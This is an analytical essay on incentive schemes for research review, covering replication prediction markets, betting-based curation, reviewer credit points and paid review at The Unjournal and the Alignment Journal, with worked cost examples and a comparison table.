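In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens. A contract might pay $1 if a second team repeats an experiment and gets the same result. If it trades at 70 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is about 70%. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was the first to suggest prediction markets for scientific studies. In *Bets As Signals of Article Quality*, he compares them with Harry Crane's proposal that authors back their own papers with money. Under this scheme, authors set aside a sum, choose the odds and specify what would count as a successful replication. A challenger then puts up a stake. If the replication fails, the challenger takes both sums, minus the cost of the attempt; otherwise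 the authors win.

Crane argues that authors know more about their papers than traders do, and that a bet gives them a direct reason not to mislead anyone. He also worries that a market would let a mistaken consensus suppress surprising results. Hanson replies that authors could have a friend accept their bet, and that outsiders can't tell whether a small bet reflects doubt or a lack of money. He expects authors to trade in an open market anyway, because other traders would rate a paper lower if its authors didn't trade.

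On consensus, Hanson says only that a measure of quality should reflect the views of people other than the authors, as peer review does. That doesn't answer Crane's worry, because reviewers can share a mistaken consensus too. A better answer is that a market, unlike a conference, pays people who bet against the consensus and turn out to be right.

Hanson also suggests labelling a paper as reliable for as long as somebody is offering to bet at 19 to 1 that it would survive a check. At those odds, the person making the offer breaks even if the paper has a 5% chance of being wrong. People could bet this way on errors in mathematical proofs, which would suit machine learning.

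The odds offered on a proof mean little unless the sum is large enough to pay someone to check it. Suppose that checking takes six hours, which the checker values at $300, and that she expects 5% of such proofs to fail. She will check only if she can win more than $6,000 when she finds a mistake ($300 / 0.05). If the offer is $19 against $1, nobody will check, and the lack of a challenger is not evidence that the proof is correct.

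Replications also need funding, so Hanson proposes an audit lottery, which takes a small percentage of all bets. Suppose traders have bet $5,000 on a paper, the levy is 2% and a replication costs $10,000. The levy raises only $100, so the organisers gamble it together with all the bets, with a 1% chance of multiplying everything by 100. If they win, the replication goes ahead and the traders have 100 times as much at stake. Otherwise, the traders lose everything they bet. The average payoff is unchanged, but few researchers would want to bet on those terms.

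### What the replication markets found

Anna Dreber and colleagues tested prediction markets in 2015 with studies that the Reproducibility Project: Psychology was about to repeat. Peng (2015), in *Prediction Markets for Science*, reports that they recruited psychology researchers to bet on which studies would replicate, and that the bets predicted the results better than a survey did. Other teams then ran markets alongside their own replication projects. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes two of these markets, one covering 18 studies in experimental economics and the other 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*.

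*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, with 103 findings. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets were right about 76 of 104 findings (73%) and a survey measure about 68 of 103 (66%). It counts one more finding for the markets than the pooled study does. A market counted as predicting success if its final price was above 50 cents on the dollar.

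About half the findings tested in large social science replication projects have replicated, so guessing would be right about half the time. Both methods clearly did better. The markets' lead over the surveys is less certain, because it is only eight findings. If the two methods disagreed on 20 findings, for example, the markets would have been right on 14 and the surveys on six, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

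A forecasting project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, also found little difference between markets and surveys. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* reports a correlation of 0.935 between market prices and survey forecasts, though this is based on only 12 pairs of forecasts, and some people took part in both. Still, a conference that wanted forecasts could probably get most of the benefit from a well-designed survey, which is easier to run and doesn't involve betting.

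Peng objects that traders contribute opinions, not data, and that only an experiment can show whether a hypothesis is true. The pooled results partly answer this objection, because a filter only needs opinions that are better than chance. Market prices could help decide which papers to check first, and *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* used a market to pick studies for replication. But the markets were wrong in 28 of 104 forecasts, which is too many for a conference to reject papers on a market price alone.

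Peng's objection is stronger for errors that nobody has looked for. If no trader has checked a proof, the price can reflect only how often similar papers are wrong, and a paper with a hidden mistake will trade at the same price as a sound one. Psychology may also be an easier field for prediction markets. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* notes that even lay people seem to predict replication better than chance, perhaps because some claims sound implausible. The abstract of a paper on optimisation theory would help a lay person much less.

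### What a market for machine learning could bet on

A prediction market needs an outcome that settles the bets. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* explains that markets work best when someone can judge the outcome objectively at a set time, whereas scientists usually reach consensus about a hypothesis gradually. It suggests betting on the result of a particular experiment rather than on the hypothesis itself. In machine learning, people could bet on whether a method will still beat a named baseline when an independent team reruns the code, or whether a panel will confirm an error in a proof within a year.

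Novelty and importance have no such test. A market could pay out based on a paper's citations after three years, but traders would then be predicting popularity and would sensibly bet on famous laboratories and fashionable topics. High prices would draw more readers to those papers, which would help them gain the citations that traders had bet on.

A market can also settle bets by a committee's judgement. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, applied a market to an official assessment of research. A similar market on conference acceptance could reduce the noise in decisions, because the price of a contract would reflect how committees in general would judge the paper. Suppose 60% of possible committees would accept one paper and 40% would accept another. A single committee could easily accept the second and reject the first,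 but well-informed traders would price contracts that pay $1 on acceptance at 60 and 40 cents. The prices would also reflect any bias that all committees share, since traders would lose money by ignoring it.

The bigger problem for a conference is finding enough traders. If 10,000 researchers each traded on ten ICML 2026 submissions, the average paper would get about four traders, roughly the number of reviewers it has now. Many traders would prefer papers they had already heard of, so obscure papers would get fewer. Under peer review, the conference assigns reviewers to obscure papers too.

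### Staking money on what deserves attention

In a curation market, people stake money or reputation on which works deserve attention and gain if their judgement proves right. One type is a list that token holders control. To add a paper, someone deposits tokens, and anyone who objects can match the deposit. The token holders then vote. The winner gets their deposit back along with part of the loser's, and the rest of the loser's deposit goes to voters in the majority.

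This gives voters a reason to guess what other voters will choose, and the safest guess is often the paper by the best-known authors. Buyers can also coordinate to control the list. If there are a million tokens but people usually cast only 50,000 in a vote, a group that buys 50,001 can list all its own papers and remove its rivals'. On LessWrong, users at least have to earn heavier votes by writing things that others like.

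Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a different approach in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (2015), where he credits Vlad Zamfir with developing many of the ideas. He sets out a full design in *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs*. People bet for or against each post by predicting what a trusted judge would decide if asked. Readers' software can hide posts with more money against them than for them. A day or two later, the judge inspects a small sample of posts. Bets on posts the judge never inspects are refunded.

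Suppose Ann bets $40 that the judge would approve a paper, and Ben and Cara bet $15 each that the judge would reject it. Only $30 of Ann's money has a matching bet, so she risks 75 cents of each dollar she bet.

| What the judge does | Ann ends up with | Ben and Cara end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the paper | $70 | $0 |
| Rejects the paper | $10 | $60 |
| Never looks at it | $40 | $30 |

If Ben is 90% sure that the judge would reject the paper, he expects to gain 80 cents per dollar bet if the judge inspects it. But Buterin supposes the judge may have time for fewer than one post in 10,000. Ben's $15 would then earn about a tenth of a cent on average. That might be enough for a program that spots spam, but not for someone who has to read a proof. Even if the judge inspected a tenth of all papers, Ben would have to stake $3,750 to cover $300 worth of his time, and somebody would have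 to bet as much against him. Buterin's alternative is to inspect posts more often when people have bet more on them, which would help with disputed papers but not with ignored ones.

Careful bettors can win only what others lose. Buterin expects much of that money to come from spammers who bet on their own posts, and he suggests that a forum could require everyone to bet a small sum on what they post. At a conference, authors would lose heavily because most of them overrate their chances. At even odds and the NeurIPS 2021 acceptance rate of 25.8%, authors who bet on acceptance would lose 48 cents per dollar on average, and a trader could collect that money by betting against every paper without reading any. To prevent this, the odds would have to move with the betting. Buterin describes automated market makers that adjust the odds this way, but someone has to put up capital for each one.

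A group that secretly bets on its own weak paper risks losing money to anyone who notices. But if few people trade, probably nobody will notice, and a small sum could make the paper look well supported. Authors who have hidden a flaw in their paper could also bet against it. A reader raised a similar worry about spammers, and Buterin answered that they would win nothing unless somebody else bet in favour. That is a good answer for spam, but a paper from a respected group would attract honest bets in its favour that the authors could win.

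Buterin recommends the scheme only for removing obvious spam and scams. On more subjective questions, he thinks votes should show what the community believes, not what it expects a judge to say. The scheme might therefore help arXiv find papers with invented references, but it is badly suited to deciding which papers deserve a talk at NeurIPS. The judge could also cheat by betting before announcing a decision, so Buterin would replace the single judge with a DAO, an organisation whose members govern it by voting on a blockchain.

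Several readers of Buterin's proposal built versions of it. One ran an experiment on r/ethtrader, a Reddit forum about cryptocurrency, that removed a post if the bets stayed against it for an hour. The developer expected most bets against posts to win nothing, because nobody would defend plain spam, yet those bettors would still pay transaction fees. In another project, members bet on how many likes a suggested tweet would get, which rewards people for predicting popularity. Neither developer gives figures on how often the bets matched a judge's decision or whether readers saw better posts.

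ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes Merging DAOs and Prediction Markets to Support Creators* reports that in February 2026 Buterin reviewed about ten years of attempts to reward online content with cryptocurrency, including Steemit, BitClout and Zora, then proposed another model that combines DAOs and prediction markets.

### Credits and awards for reviewers

Conferences could instead keep their reviewers and give them stronger incentives to review well. Zhong proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, which people would earn by reviewing and could spend at any participating conference.

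| Ways to earn points | | Ways to spend points | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish an ordinary review | 1 | Skip an assigned reviewing duty | 5 |
| Finish an emergency review | 2 | Free a co-author from reciprocal reviewing | 10 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | 3 extra | Request another expert reviewer for one's paper | 50 |
| | | Get free conference registration | 100 |

The numbers are illustrative. At ICML 2026's average of 5.2 reviews per person, an ordinary reviewer would need about 19 conferences to earn free registration. Authors would also put down a deposit of perhaps 10 points per submission, refunded if the conference accepted the paper or judged it a fair attempt. Unlike a cap on submissions, the deposit would penalize submitting an unready paper, even for someone who submits only one.

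Zhong defends the deposit by pointing out that the two NeurIPS committees agreed most about clear rejections. But in 2021 each committee confirmed 85% of the other's rejections, when committees deciding at random would have confirmed 77%. Keeping the deposit only when every reviewer gives a low rating, as Zhong suggests, is safer than keeping it after any rejection. The organisers could use the 2021 data to check how often a second set of reviewers agreed about papers that all the first reviewers had rated low.

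To limit abuse, Zhong would cap how often people can earn or spend points in a given way, require more points for repeated requests, and let a paper's other reviewers and AC take points away for a bad review. Nobody could sell points or give them away, because well-funded groups would otherwise buy privileges. But the extra expert review partly undermines this ban. The author spends 50 points and the new reviewer earns 50, so if a friend can volunteer, the author can transfer points to the friend and may get a favourable review in return. To prevent this, the AC would have to choose the reviewer without the author's involvement.

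Newcomers would start with some points and face lighter penalties for a period. Zhong concedes that no experiment supports the scheme and that it works best if several conferences adopt it, which is hard because they rarely coordinate. Conferences could test it by letting only a random half of their reviewers earn points. Although Zhong argues that conferences can't rewind history to compare different rules, they can apply different rules at the same time, as ICML did with its two LLM policies.

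Free registration for good reviewers is the closest thing to credits that conferences already use. According to Zhong, NeurIPS 2025 offered it to an estimated 1,900 or more people. ICML 2026's award for the top 25% of reviewers would cover about 4,300 people, if the percentage refers to main-track reviewers. No published comparison seems to show whether these awards improved the reviews. The awards also depend on ratings, which reviewers can raise by padding their reviews.

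Conferences can also charge authors money. IJCAI-ECAI 2026, another AI conference, charges $100 for each paper after an author's first. Zhong prefers points because a fee high enough to deter anyone would also exclude researchers without funding. This objection is reasonable, but points also favour people with spare time to review.

### Paying reviewers

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research that is already public, mainly in economics and policy. It publishes their reports and numerical ratings instead of accepting or rejecting the work, so readers can see how far the evaluators disagree. The Unjournal's *Team Discussion* (2026) discusses whether the organisation should take on more technical AI safety research without duplicating other venues. One possible subject is Toby Ord's October 2025 post on how well reinforcement learning scales, whose conclusion depends on a chain of numerical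 inferences. The post got more attention after an EA Forum event in February 2026. It is a good candidate for paid evaluation because few of the many people who vote on such a post will check each inference.

*The Alignment Journal* pays reviewers and decides whether to publish the papers they review. It opened to all authors on 22 October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal. They name three innovations: paid reviewers who get public credit, published summaries of the reviews, and the use of LLMs in the journal's own work.

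Authors first post a preprint under their names, then submit the paper to the journal. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor, whose job is similar to an AC's. The journal lists the paper on its website, and people can offer to review it. If the journal accepts the paper, a reviewer writes a short account of its strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, which appears next to the authors' abstract. Readers therefore learn much more than that the paper was accepted, but they learn nothing from the reviews of rejected papers.

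*The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* says that a paper must be correct, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The journal welcomes refutations of published results and precise conceptual arguments, which are hard to publish elsewhere. It generally declines benchmark papers and surveys without deep synthesis.

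Its founders argue that existing venues serve alignment badly. They say conferences draw on a narrow pool of rushed, weakly motivated reviewers and favour short-term gains in capability over understanding, while forums give deep expert review only to the most popular posts. The founders have an interest in this criticism because it is their case for a new journal. The evidence on reviewers' heavy workloads and missed errors supports part of their argument, as does the short life of expert review on the Alignment Forum. But nobody seems to have tested whether conferences reject conceptual alignment papers more often than equally good papers on other subjects.

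The founders initially proposed paying $100 per review plus $20 per page, and doubling that amount if the review was excellent. A reviewer would get another $100 for each week the review came in before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted one week early, would pay $600. An excellent one would pay $500 more, or $100 an hour if it took five more hours. At ICML, the most a reviewer could get for those extra hours is free registration.

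Editors would still have to recognise an excellent review, and might mistake length for quality. But an action editor with one or two papers can look more closely than an area chair with 14. The early bonus may be a mistake for papers with difficult proofs, because it would pay a reviewer $100 to finish a week sooner whether or not she had checked every step, and nobody may discover what she skipped.

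The founders tried a simpler scheme for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary, or about $850 per paper in total. The first reports came promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply to authors after the conference. The scheme had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference deadline may explain the prompt reports. King and Worthington's comparison of an LLM with paid academics also suggests that payment doesn't guarantee better reviews than an LLM can write.

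Paid review would be expensive for a large conference. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. At that rate, reviewing ICML's 24,661 submissions in 2026 would cost about $74 million. Their journal is far smaller, and donors are paying for its first year.

Review by self-nominated volunteers may also be more exposed to favouritism than conference review. Reviewers can see the authors' names on the preprint, which may help famous authors, as it did in the WSDM trial. Volunteers should be people who want to read the paper, but some may be the authors' friends. Editors therefore need to check volunteers for conflicts of interest as well as expertise, which is hard in a field where many people know each other.

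When submissions opened, the Alignment Journal listed four papers as under review. Together they needed nine reviewers but had only three, and two of the papers had none. It is too early to tell whether the payments will attract enough experts.

The table below rates each design against six failings of current filters. "Tested" means someone has measured whether the design helps, even if only in another field. "Argued" means there is a plausible reason to expect it to help, and "unaddressed" means the design offers no specific remedy.

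| Design | Noise | Errors missed | Low effort | Collusion | Crowding by popularity | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication markets | Argued | Tested (social science) | Argued | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed |
| Authors' bets on their own papers | Unaddressed | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued | Unaddressed |
| Lists run by token holders | Unaddressed | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Argued |
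| Bets on a judge's decision | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued |
| OpenReview Points | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued |
| Free registration for top reviewers | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Argued | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Unaddressed |
| The Unjournal | Argued | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued | Unaddressed |
| Alignment Journal | Unaddressed | Argued | Argued | Unaddressed | Argued | Unaddressed |
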